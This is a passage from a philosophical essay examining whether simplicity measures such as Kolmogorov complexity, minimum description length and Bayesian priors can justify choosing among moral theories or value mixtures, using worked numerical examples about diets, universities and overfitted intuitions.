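Suppose a program could calculate K(x) for every whole number x. A slightly longer program could then go through the numbers in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. If this search program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 40 to specify the million, then about 10,040 bits are enough to print a number that needs at least a million. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate K(x) for every whole number.

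A procedure can approach K(x) from above, but not from below. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes running every program up to a certain length for longer and longer, and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program eventually falls to K(x), but there is no general way to tell when, because a shorter program may still be running.

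The minimum-complexity rule is hard to apply to utility functions. To show that one function is simpler than another, a person needs a short program for the first and a proof that no program for the second is as short. She can usually find the program but not the proof. If she adopts the simplest function found so far, she may have to give it up when a mathematician finds a shorter program for a rival, even though she has learned nothing new about the things she cares about.

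She could settle for an estimate. Vitányi defends using ordinary file compressors on natural data, assuming that such data contain mainly the kinds of regularity a good compressor finds. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes she can somehow learn the complexities she needs.

### Why the rule tends to keep one value system

The commenter's admissible set contains every weighted average of a person's value systems, a form that Harsanyi's theorem supports under its assumptions. The rule selects the weights for which

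K(w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ)

is smallest. Almost all possible weights have endless patternless digits, and a mixture that used them would have no finite program, so in practice the candidates are weights such as 1/2 or 0.37.

Giving all the weight to one system is always an option, and the result is exactly as complex as that system. The rule can therefore select a mixture only if that mixture is at least as simple as the simplest single system.

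This is hard to achieve. Suppose the woman at dinner has a concern for enjoyment that takes 3,000 bits to describe and a concern for animals that takes 5,000. The two are unrelated, so a program for one doesn't help to shorten the other. Anyone who has a mixture U of the two, and also has the enjoyment system U₁, can recover the animal system by subtraction:

U₂ = (U − w₁U₁) / w₂.

If the weights are simple, this calculation might take 100 bits. The mixture must then take at least 4,900 bits, since otherwise the mixture plus the subtraction would describe the animal system in fewer than 5,000. Enjoyment alone takes 3,000 bits, so the rule would select it.

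Under the rule, she should stop caring about animals. If her concern for animals were the simpler one, she should stop caring about enjoyment instead. Neither result depends on how much the two concerns matter to her or on any argument about pigs. Similarly, a mother who likes sugar would probably have to stop loving her daughter, because a liking for sugar is easier to describe.

### When a mixture wins

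The minimum-complexity rule can select a mixture of value systems if their complications cancel out. Suppose a student is choosing between four universities along a line, 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours from her home town. Some of her family live in the town and some at the far end of the line, and most of her friends live an hour from the town.

True Kolmogorov complexity is not very informative for lists of four numbers, so this illustration uses short formulas instead. Here n is the number of hours, and a formula counts as simpler if its highest power of n is lower.

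| Value system | 0 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family (u₁) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (n − 2)² |
| Friends (u₂) | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 − (n − 1)² |
| Half of each | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 − n |

The family formula contains n² and the friends formula contains −n², so only equal weights cancel the squares. The rule therefore selects equal weights, and the student should stay in her home town. This result is attractive because she keeps both concerns and gets a clear way to combine them.

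Now suppose she also values independence, which grows with distance: u₃ = (0, 1, 2, 3), or simply n. If she gives family and friends a weight of ¼ each and independence ½, she gets

¼(4, 1, 0, 1) + ¼(2, 3, 2, −1) + ½(0, 1, 2, 3) = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5).

This formula contains no n, so it is the simplest available. Under the rule, she should now be indifferent among all four universities, although each of her three concerns gives her a reason to prefer some of them.

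If family and friends each have weight w and independence has the rest, her overall utility is 6w + (1 − 4w)n. She prefers to be nearer home if w is above ¼ and further away if it is below ¼. The rule selects w = ¼, the only value at which she has no preference about distance.

A flat average of this kind doesn't always exist. With a finite list of outcomes, it exists exactly when no change in their probabilities would be an improvement according to every system. Before the student valued independence, both her systems ranked 0 hours above 3, so no weights could make her indifferent.

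Real people's concerns do agree about some things. Suppose a fifth outcome is that the student dies in a crash on the way, and all three systems rate it at −100. Every mixture of them then rates it at −100 too. But the weights ¼, ¼ and ½ still give each university 1.5, so under the rule she should care about surviving the journey but be indifferent about which university she reaches.

### The choice of programming language

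Suppose one mixture takes 3,000 bits and another 3,050, and switching languages can change either figure by up to 300. In the second language, the first mixture might take 3,300 bits and the other 2,750, which would reverse their order. The order is certain to stay the same only if the original gap is more than 600 bits.

As with explanations of behaviour, one can design a language to favour a chosen answer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine built to make a row of zeros more complex than any other string of the same length. A similarly designed language could make complete indifference more complex than some other set of values, so that the rule would not select it.

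Nobody would choose such a language in good faith, but people could reasonably disagree about less extreme ones. A utilitarian might want a language with a built-in command for measuring welfare, while a Kantian might want a command for checking whether people have consented. Each could then state their own theory more briefly than the other's. To agree on a language, they would have to settle much of their original disagreement.

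The weights are especially sensitive to the choice of language. Suppose the shortest description of any mixture consists of both systems followed by the weights. A whole-number percentage needs at most 7 bits, because 7 bits can distinguish 128 values. The descriptions of a mixture with 50% weight on animals and one with 99% therefore differ in length by at most about 7 bits. The two mixtures would lead to very different lives, yet a change of language could easily reverse which one is simpler.

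### The choice of units

The commenter's rule also has to deal with the arbitrary units of a utility function. Doubling every number in the woman's animal system has the same effect as doubling its relative weight, so she would refuse the meat she used to eat even though the weights assigned to the systems were still equal.

All the old overall rankings are still available. She can restore her original one with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If someone had multiplied the animal system by 1.37 instead, she would need 137/237 and 100/237. These fractions take longer to write than 1/2, so a rule that favours short weights would favour a different ranking in each case, and her diet would depend on the unit used to record her concern for animals.

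A defender of the rule can avoid this by comparing rankings instead of utility functions. Each ranking of gambles corresponds to many utility functions that differ only in their zero and unit, and the defender could measure the ranking's complexity by the simplest of them. Rescaling a system would then change nothing, because the same rankings would be available with the same complexities.

This removes the dependence on units, but among mixtures that keep both concerns, the rule still favours whichever rate of exchange makes the program shortest. It might be shorter to write that a minute of pain outweighs exactly one mouthful of bacon than that it outweighs 1.37 mouthfuls, but nothing about pain or bacon makes the round number more likely to be right.

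### Excluding trivial functions

The obvious way to prevent indifference is to exclude every function that gives all outcomes the same value. The simplest of the student's remaining mixtures include n and 3 − n. The first puts all the weight on independence, so she would move as far away as possible. The second divides the weight between family and friends, so she would stay at home.

The two preferences tie if we measure complexity by the power of n. If we also count symbols, the preference for distance is simpler, because n is shorter than 3 − n. But someone could just as well describe each university by m, the number of hours it saves compared with the furthest one. Since m = 3 − n, the preference for staying at home becomes m and the preference for distance becomes 3 − m, so the rule now selects staying at home. Excluding flat functions also doesn't exclude nearly flat ones, such as that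 of someone who cares only about surviving the journey.

Anyone who makes this exclusion must assume that at least one evaluative judgement, that some outcomes are better than others, is not an error. Few people would object to that. But if her confidence in this judgement entitles her to exclude a function, so does her confidence that torturing someone for fun is wrong. She could exclude every function that contradicts a judgement she is sure of. The rule would then give more sensible answers, but mainly because of those judgements. She would also be treating them as infallible while giving her other judgements no weight.

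### Charging for the judgements a theory gets wrong

A more gradual approach lets every judgement count without treating any as certain. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle for statistics in 1978. Broadly, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) puts it, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states its simplest version as choosing the hypothesis H that minimises

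L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when the hypothesis is already known and only its errors need to be recorded. Grünwald's example is a set of scattered points on a graph. A straight line is short to describe but misses many of them. A curve that bends through every point makes no errors but takes a long description, and it usually predicts new points badly because it has reproduced the random scatter in the old ones, which is called overfitting. A fairly simple curve that passes near most of the points usually gives the shortest total.

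In ethics, the data could be a person's moral judgements. Suppose she has compared 1,000 pairs of acts and decided which was better in each. She is considering three theories, as well as indifference, which predicts nothing, so recording each judgement under it takes 1 bit. To calculate the totals for the three theories, she has to assume a rate, e, at which judgements depart from the correct theory. Each judgement then takes log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits if a theory gets it right and log₂(1/e) bits if it gets it wrong. At a rate of 5%, these are about 0.07 and 4.3 bits.

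| Theory | Length in bits | Judgements it gets wrong | Total if e = 30% | Total if e = 5% | Total if e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 10 | Predicts none | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Short theory | 100 | 200 | 859 | 1,024 | 2,094 |
| Medium theory | 400 | 50 | 976 | 686 | 900 |
| Long theory | 700 | 10 | 1,227 | 816 | 801 |

This repair never selects indifference, so it solves the problem it was meant to solve. But the theory it does select depends on the assumed error rate. Someone who thinks 30% of her judgements are mistaken should accept the short theory, someone who thinks 5% are should accept the medium one, and someone who thinks almost none are should accept the long one. Someone who allowed no errors at all would have to reject all three, and would be left with a list of her own judgements.

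She could estimate the rate from the data, as statisticians do, by choosing the value that gives the shortest total. That would favour the medium theory with a rate of 5%. But this rate measures how often her judgements depart from a convenient summary of them. Grünwald says the principle has the advantage of a clear meaning whether or not there is an underlying truth. For the same reason, a short total doesn't show that the 50 exceptions are mistakes. The theory might leave out something that mattered in each of those cases.

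She must also assume that her errors are random, because the calculation gives each judgement the same independent chance of being wrong. Suppose she grew up among people who ate pork and therefore excuses cruelty to pigs in every case she considers. Her mistake is consistent, so a theory can include it by adding the few bits needed to write "unless they are pigs". If that saves her from recording 40 exceptions, the principle selects the theory that keeps the prejudice.

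The principle also differs from the commenter's rule in that it favours simplicity less strongly as judgements accumulate. If she considered 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000, and each theory failed in the same proportion of cases, the theories would stay the same length but their errors would take ten times as many bits to encode. At a rate of 5%, the long theory would then win with a total of 1,865 bits, against 3,264 for the medium one. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that it is wise to prefer simple models when data are few, even if the truth is complex. The commenter's rule does not use judgements once the admissible set is fixed, so adding more could not make it select a longer theory.

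### Averaging over theories

Instead of choosing one theory, she could spread her credence over several and act on the average, as people do under moral uncertainty. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* describes a standard way to favour simpler hypotheses, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, though its author finds it unsatisfying on its own. A program of L bits receives an initial probability proportional to

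2^(−L),

so every extra bit halves its share. A theory of 10 bits would get eight times the credence of one with 13. A theory 100 bits shorter than its nearest rival would get about 10³⁰ times as much, and the average would be almost indistinguishable from the simplest theory alone.

Averaging does handle indifference well, because a flat function adds the same amount to every option and so cannot affect a choice, however much credence it receives. If the student gives 90% credence to indifference, 8% to n and 2% to 3 − n, her average is 1.35 + 0.08n + 0.02(3 − n) = 1.41 + 0.06n, and she goes to the furthest university. However, if she found n and 3 − n equally simple, they would receive equal credence and cancel out, and she would be indifferent again.

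If she also updates on her moral judgements by Bayes' rule, each theory's credence becomes proportional to

2^(−[L(H) + L(D | H)]).

The exponent is the total from the table. At an error rate of 5%, the medium theory's total is 130 bits shorter than the long theory's, so its credence is about 10³⁹ times as high. Averaging then leads to nearly the same choices as minimum description length and depends on the same assumptions about how often judgements are wrong and whether the errors are scattered.

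It also requires a common scale for the theories, and MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to this problem. Weighting by simplicity makes the problem worse, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. If multiplying all of a theory's utilities by 10¹⁰⁰ takes 30 extra bits, the new theory gets about a billionth of the original's credence, but its utilities are 10¹⁰⁰ times as large. The theories with the largest numbers would therefore determine the average. Rescaling every theory's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this, but the result would again depend on extreme outcomes, which was a problem for Peitler and Schlag's rule.

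Averaging requires a further assumption that minimum description length does not. With minimum description length, she can treat her preference for short theories as a way to avoid overfitting. If she averages, using 2^(−L) as her credence that a theory is correct, she must think, before considering any cases, that there is a correct theory her judgements could be mistaken about and that it is probably short.

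## Whether simplicity is a reason to accept a moral theory

Scientists often prefer simple theories, and their reasons might also support the idea that the correct moral theory is short. But simplicity can mean two things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls elegance and parsimony. A theory is elegant if its principles are few and concise, and parsimonious if it posits few kinds of thing. The two can conflict, as when astronomers kept the laws of planetary motion simple by positing an extra planet, Neptune.

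The commenter's rule favours elegance, since Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a description. Many philosophical appeals to Occam's razor are about parsimony instead. Some philosophers, for example, use the razor to argue that there are no moral facts. That argument doesn't help to choose between utilitarianism and a longer theory.

### Why simple curves predict better

Suppose a seedling grows exactly 1 cm a week, but someone measuring it carelessly records 0, 2, 1 and 3 cm in weeks 0 to 3. A cubic curve, whose formula contains x³, can pass through all four points, but it predicts a height of 14 cm in week 4. The best straight line, 0.3 + 0.8x, misses every point but predicts 3.5 cm, which is much closer to the true height of 4 cm. The cubic curve overfits, meaning that it fits the measurement errors as well as the growth.

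The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended simplicity as a way to avoid this, using a criterion developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The criterion balances how well a type of curve fits against how complicated it is. If the errors follow a bell curve of known width e, it amounts to choosing the type of curve with the lowest value of

(sum of squared misses) / 2e² + k,

where k is the highest power of x in the formula. The squared misses add up to 5 for the best flat line, 1.8 for the best straight line and 0 for the cubic. A parabola doesn't help here, because the best one is the straight line.

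| Typical error (e) | Flat line | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 10.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 cm | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 cm | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

If her errors are small, she should treat the wiggles as real and choose the cubic. If they are typically 1 cm, she should choose the straight line. If they are typically 2 cm, she doesn't even have enough reason to say that the seedling is growing.

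The same reasoning seems to apply to ethics. Suppose the numbers are someone's judgements, in hundreds of pounds, of what a careless driver owes a cyclist who misses 0, 1, 2 or 3 weeks of work. She thinks the driver owes less for two weeks than for one, which looks like a mistake. As with minimum description length, the more such mistakes we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer.

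The first of two difficulties is finding out how large the errors are. The gardener can measure the seedling again with a better ruler. If the judge of compensation asks herself the same question next week, she will learn only how much her answers vary, not whether a dislike of cyclists leads her to halve every figure.

The other difficulty is that Forster and Sober recommended Akaike's criterion for predicting new data, and here the new data would be more of her own judgements. A straight line fitted to the halved figures might predict her next judgement very well and still put the driver's payment at half of what he owes.

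Statisticians also disagree about how much simplicity should count. Akaike's criterion applies a penalty of 1 for each extra power of x. The rival Bayesian information criterion applies a penalty of (log n)/2, where n is the number of data points, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 judgements. One reply is that the two have different aims, since Akaike's is designed for accurate prediction and the Bayesian one for finding the theory that is most probably true. *Sober as a Judge* (2016) raises the further worry that Sober's defence of parsimony relies partly on how well such methods perform as the amount of data grows without limit.

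### Overfitting in moral theories

In *Moral Overfitting*, the philosopher Audrey Powers argues that ethicists run the same risk as the gardener. Others had already raised the worry about philosophical methods more generally. Powers cites several of them, including the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2002 about errors in our evolved intuitions on bioethics.

Powers distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A moral law has no exceptions and helps to make acts right or wrong. A moral model predicts whether an act is right from the descriptive facts of the case, and it can be useful even if it is partly false. Biologists have no exceptionless law of cell membranes, but they have a model that predicts what can pass through one. Similarly, someone may believe that the right act is the one that will actually have the best results. She can't see the future, so she might use a model on which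 the right act is the one with the best foreseeable results.

Powers's main example of an overfitted model comes from Kant. One version of Kant's categorical imperative requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. It does not distinguish between men and women, and it seems to condemn marriages in which the husband rules. Kant nevertheless accepted such marriages and claimed that husbands are superior to wives. Powers does not try to reconstruct how Kant reached this view, but adding it to the imperative makes the imperative agree with what people around him believed, much as extra powers of x make a curve pass through stray points.

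The addition is ad hoc, and with enough such additions a model could fit any set of judgements. It also leads to further mistakes, since a model that includes the superiority of husbands will probably also justify unequal incomes and keeping women out of public life. A more rigid model would have conflicted with the common opinion about marriage, and that conflict might have prompted Kant to question it.

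Powers considers several remedies that scientists use. They often test a model on data they held back while building it, but ethicists may not have enough good data to spare, and it isn't clear which cases they should hold back. Scientists also check whether different models agree, but good moral models already agree about easy cases such as promise-breaking, and we want help with the cases where they disagree. Powers would use simplicity only to choose between models that are equally good in every other relevant respect.

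Powers suggests that a theorist should revise her model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the ordinary trolley case and the case of pushing a man off a footbridge. It does not clearly generate one of Frances Kamm's cases, in which a tractor is also heading for the five people, and the trolley, if diverted, would hit someone whose body would stop the tractor. If the theorist's model implies something strange about the tractor case, she might reasonably leave the model unchanged.

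This would stop bizarre cases from distorting a theory, but it wouldn't have helped Kant. Whether a husband may command his wife is a simple question about a common situation, and people in Kant's time answered it confidently. Simplicity gives the right result here because Kant started from a principle that covers everyone. The principle that only men's interests count is just as short, and a theorist who started from it would have to add something to include women.

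Powers assumes there are moral facts, and sets aside the question of how anyone could check a model's predictions against them. A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but Powers admits there is no comparable way to find out whether one should divert the trolley. This affects the diagnosis of overfitting as well as the remedy. A theory overfits our judgements only if matching them more closely takes it further from the moral facts, and without access to those facts it is hard to tell when that has happened.

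### Whether short theories are more likely to be true

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examined four explanations of why parsimony helps in science. He concluded that none of them supports physicalism, the view that mental states are ultimately physical, or nominalism, the view that there are red things but no such thing as redness. Sober (2015), in *Parsimony in philosophy*, was more cautious, but also found that many philosophical appeals to parsimony do not match the justified ones in science. Huemer did not test his four explanations on theories of right and wrong, where some of them give parsimony more support.

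The simplest explanation of why simplicity counts in a theory's favour appeals to the past success of science. Scientists prefer simple theories and have discovered a great deal, so the preference probably leads towards the truth. Huemer objects that philosophers have no comparable record of agreement, successful predictions or new technology, and this is true of moral philosophers too.

Another explanation starts from the fact that theories have a minimum complexity but no maximum. Probabilities must add up to 1, so they have to shrink towards zero as theories get more complicated. For example, someone could give a probability of 1/2 to the theories with one principle, 1/4 to those with two, 1/8 to those with three, and so on. Huemer thinks this argument fails for physicalism because physicalism and its rivals are not steps in an endless series. Lists of moral principles do form such a series,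 so the argument applies to them. But it only requires that the probabilities eventually shrink, so a person could consistently think that seven is the most likely number of principles.

Probability can also favour simplicity only to a limited extent, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Karl Popper. Suppose one theory holds that only suffering matters, and a second holds that suffering matters and that fairness has some weight, possibly zero. If the first theory is true, the second is too, so the first cannot be more probable. It can be more probable only if we change the second theory to give fairness a weight above zero.

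Huemer's third explanation is that there are more complicated theories than simple ones, so each complicated theory gets a smaller share of the probability. Ten plausible moral principles make ten theories with one principle each and 45 with two. Suppose someone thinks it 30% likely that the correct theory has one principle and 70% likely that it has two, and divides each share equally among the theories of that kind. Each one-principle theory then gets 3%, and each two-principle theory gets about 1.6%. She could find a one-principle theory such as utilitarianism more probable than any particular two-principle theory, and still think that morality probably has two principles. If she followed the commenter's rule and picked the single most probable theory, she would be committed to something she thinks is probably false.

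Huemer thinks the most promising explanation is that simple theories are easier for data to refute. Three points chosen at random almost never lie on a straight line, but some parabola will pass through them or extremely close to them. If the points do lie on a line, they therefore support the linear theory more strongly than the quadratic one. Similarly, identical essays from two students are evidence that they worked together, since the match would otherwise be an astonishing coincidence.

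Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* applies this reasoning to ethics. Injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness all seem wrong. A pluralist holds that each violates a separate duty, while a unifying theory holds that they are all wrong for the same reason, perhaps because they cause suffering. Suppose there are ten such kinds of act. If there is a possible duty against each, and we know nothing about which duties are real, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts. If a single feature makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidates for it, there are at most 20 combinations. The verdicts we reach then have a probability of 1/1,024 under pluralism and 1/20 under the unifying theory, which favours the unifying theory by about 51 to 1.

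The unifying theory's advantage shrinks quickly if it doesn't fit every judgement. Suppose each of our judgements has a 5% chance of being mistaken, and no feature other than suffering comes close to explaining them. If suffering explains all ten judgements, the odds favour the unifying theory by about 31 to 1. If it explains nine, the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. If it explains eight, the odds favour pluralism by about 12 to 1.

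The more errors we expect in our moral judgements, the less evidence their agreement or conflict with a theory provides. If our judgements were no better than coin tosses, any set of ten would have a probability of 1/1,024 under both theories and would favour neither. We would have to rely on how probable we thought each theory was beforehand. So a low opinion of moral intuitions supports simple principles only for someone who already has another reason to favour them.

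A pluralist can also dispute the figure of 1/1,024, which comes from giving each duty a 50% chance of being real. The acts on the list all let somebody down, so she might give each an 80% chance of being wrong before considering any judgements about them. The probability that all ten are wrong is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is higher than the unifying theory's 1/20.

Huemer gives an example in which the preference for simplicity disappears even outside philosophy. If your lamp and computer go off at the same moment, a power cut is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash. But suppose you leave both on, go away for six months and find them off when you return. Two separate failures are now more likely, because a power cut would explain this only if it started shortly before you got home. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but giving it extra credit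 for that would be arbitrary.

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, replies to Huemer and Sober that they considered only theories about what exists. Philosophers also try to state the norms behind a practice, such as what entitles us to call a belief knowledge. Lange argues that scientific reasons for preferring simplicity can apply to this work too, though more strongly in some cases than others. They support a single explanation most when the things it covers share something very specific, as the identical essays do. They support it less when those things share only something vague, or are numerous and varied.

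By this standard, the fact that many acts are wrong only weakly supports a single principle. Cruelty, cheating at cards and parking across someone's drive are all wrong, and it would be no great coincidence if they were wrong for different reasons. Consent has a more specific effect, since it can make the difference between surgery and assault, between borrowing and theft, and between a visit and a trespass. A theory that explains all of these the same way has an advantage over one that explains each separately. But this supports a unified account of consent, which could be one part of a complicated morality.

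Lange also argues from past cases in which two apparently different phenomena turned out to have the same explanation. Physicists used to attribute the current in a wire to an electric force if a nearby magnet moved and to a magnetic force if the wire moved, until Einstein explained both in the same way. Each such success makes similar explanations more credible, but only in similar subjects. Lange cites a warning that in anthropology and sociology a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it probably oversimplifies.

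Morality became simpler when people gave up exceptions that had denied slaves and women the protection of general rules. But few people would want to undo the legal distinction between murder and manslaughter, even though introducing it made the law more complicated.

### What realists and anti-realists can say

These arguments can work only if there is a moral truth for theories to match. Zhao uses "realist" for anyone who thinks there is one, including those who think that moral truths depend on human attitudes. Realists need not favour simple theories. Whether they do depends on whether they expect the truth to be simple and how much they trust their moral judgements. W. D. Ross thought that a mature person could see that breaking a promise is wrong, other things being equal, as clearly as they could see that a mathematical axiom is true. He would have rejected a theory that denied this,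 however simple it was.

Realists who think moral truth depends on human attitudes have a particular reason to expect it to be complicated. If an act is right because people would approve of it after enough reflection, the correct theory has to describe what they would approve of. Yudkowsky's evidence that human values are numerous and complex then counts directly against a short theory. Natural selection also does not guarantee that those values are consistent.

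A realist who thinks moral truth is independent of human minds can regard this complexity as a fact about psychology, and even expect it to cause errors in our judgements. But the more of our intuitions she explains as products of evolution, the less reason she has to trust the ones that support her own theory. Utilitarians, for example, rely on the intuition that suffering is bad.

Anti-realists, in Zhao's sense, deny that moral claims are true in any demanding sense. Some of them think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval rather than describing a fact. They could try to copy the realist's calculation by treating confidence in a moral claim as a feature of the attitude it expresses. The obvious feature is strength, but strength already reflects how wrong someone thinks an act is. Someone who disapproves more strongly of murder than of theft thinks murder is worse, and may be equally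 certain that both are wrong. Another proposal identifies confidence with a lack of ambivalence. Zhao replies that we have no evident reason to adjust our ambivalence by Bayes' rule.

An anti-realist might instead value simplicity because simple theories are easier to use. But most people judge everyday cases quickly without consulting a theory, and utilitarianism, though simple, is hard to apply because it requires predicting the consequences of every available act. Zhao adds that anti-realists have no common measure for comparing convenience with giving up a moral judgement. Realists can compare both by their effect on the probability that the theory is true.

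Consistency is easier to defend on practical grounds than simplicity. A person who concludes that she must stay with her sick mother and also that she must leave to join the resistance cannot do both. But she does not need a short theory to avoid this conflict, because a long list of rules can also specify which duty takes priority.

Simplicity can help people agree on public rules. If a hospital allocates kidneys strictly by waiting time, patients can check that it has followed the rule. This is a good reason to adopt the rule, and doctors can accept the rule without believing that only waiting time matters morally.

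There may also be a moral objection to complicated theories. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when to help someone being whipped depend on the person's skin colour. A principle that mentions skin colour would fit his intuitions, but fitting them doesn't justify the principle. Kagan argues that we should reject any distinction we cannot explain by a more general one, including the distinction between harming someone and letting them come to harm.

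Zhao answers that we are not obviously more committed to a general ban on unexplained distinctions than to the judgement that drowning a person is worse than failing to rescue one. If we are more committed to the judgement, we should reject the ban. Kagan's own theory must also leave a principle unexplained, since nothing more general explains why we should bring about the best results. The slaveholder's principle seems objectionable because of what it does to the people it excludes, and would be objectionable even if it were simple.

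The remaining possibility is that some people just like simple theories. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, writing as an anti-realist, said he pursued general principles out of a wish to be "whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao objects that morality also concerns what other people should do and when we may blame them. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park and I want to see a film, I shouldn't insist on the film. Likewise, I shouldn't condemn people for refusing to kill one person to save five just because I like a theory that requires the killing.

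This objection is convincing when a person's taste for simplicity affects others. It is weaker against a woman who gives up pork because she wants one principle to govern her treatment of all animals, since she imposes nothing on anyone and may get the coherence that Bennett wanted. An anti-realist can therefore have a reason beyond convenience to simplify her values, but that reason depends on her wanting to, and it weakens as her choices begin to burden other people.

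### Choosing between theories that fit equally well

Even people who would never give up a moral judgement for the sake of simplicity may use simplicity to choose between theories that fit their judgements equally well. There are often several such theories. For example, Zhao lists some of the rules that philosophers have offered to explain the common judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge: a rule against using people as a means, one against initiating a harm, and one against physical assault. A fourth rule forbids causing a harm that is more closely connected to the act than the good the act brings about.

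Simplicity is little help in choosing between the two rules, because each is about one sentence long. Further cases are more useful. Suppose a bystander could drop the man onto the track by pressing a button that opens a trapdoor. A rule against laying hands on people would seem to allow this, while a rule against using them as a means would not. Once the theorist decides whether pressing the button is permissible, one rule will fit her judgements better than the other. True ties may be rare in science too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the biologist Kent Holsinger, who thought that competing hypotheses seldom explain the same facts equally well.

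Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues against the common assumption that simplicity makes a theory more probable when everything else is equal. Choosing the simpler of two otherwise equal theories could still be a sensible policy, since a person has to act on some theory and a shorter one is easier to remember. But then she should treat her choice as provisional and not as a discovery about right and wrong.

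Nearly everyone would choose the principle that cruelty is wrong over the principle that cruelty is wrong except on 3 March 2190, even though the two agree about every act that anyone has judged so far. Someone who rejected the exception would probably explain that the date makes no difference to the victim. This is a moral reason, and it would still apply in a language where the principle with the exception was shorter. An exception for insects would take fewer words than the one for the date, but whether a moral theory should include it depends on whether insects can suffer and how much their suffering matters.
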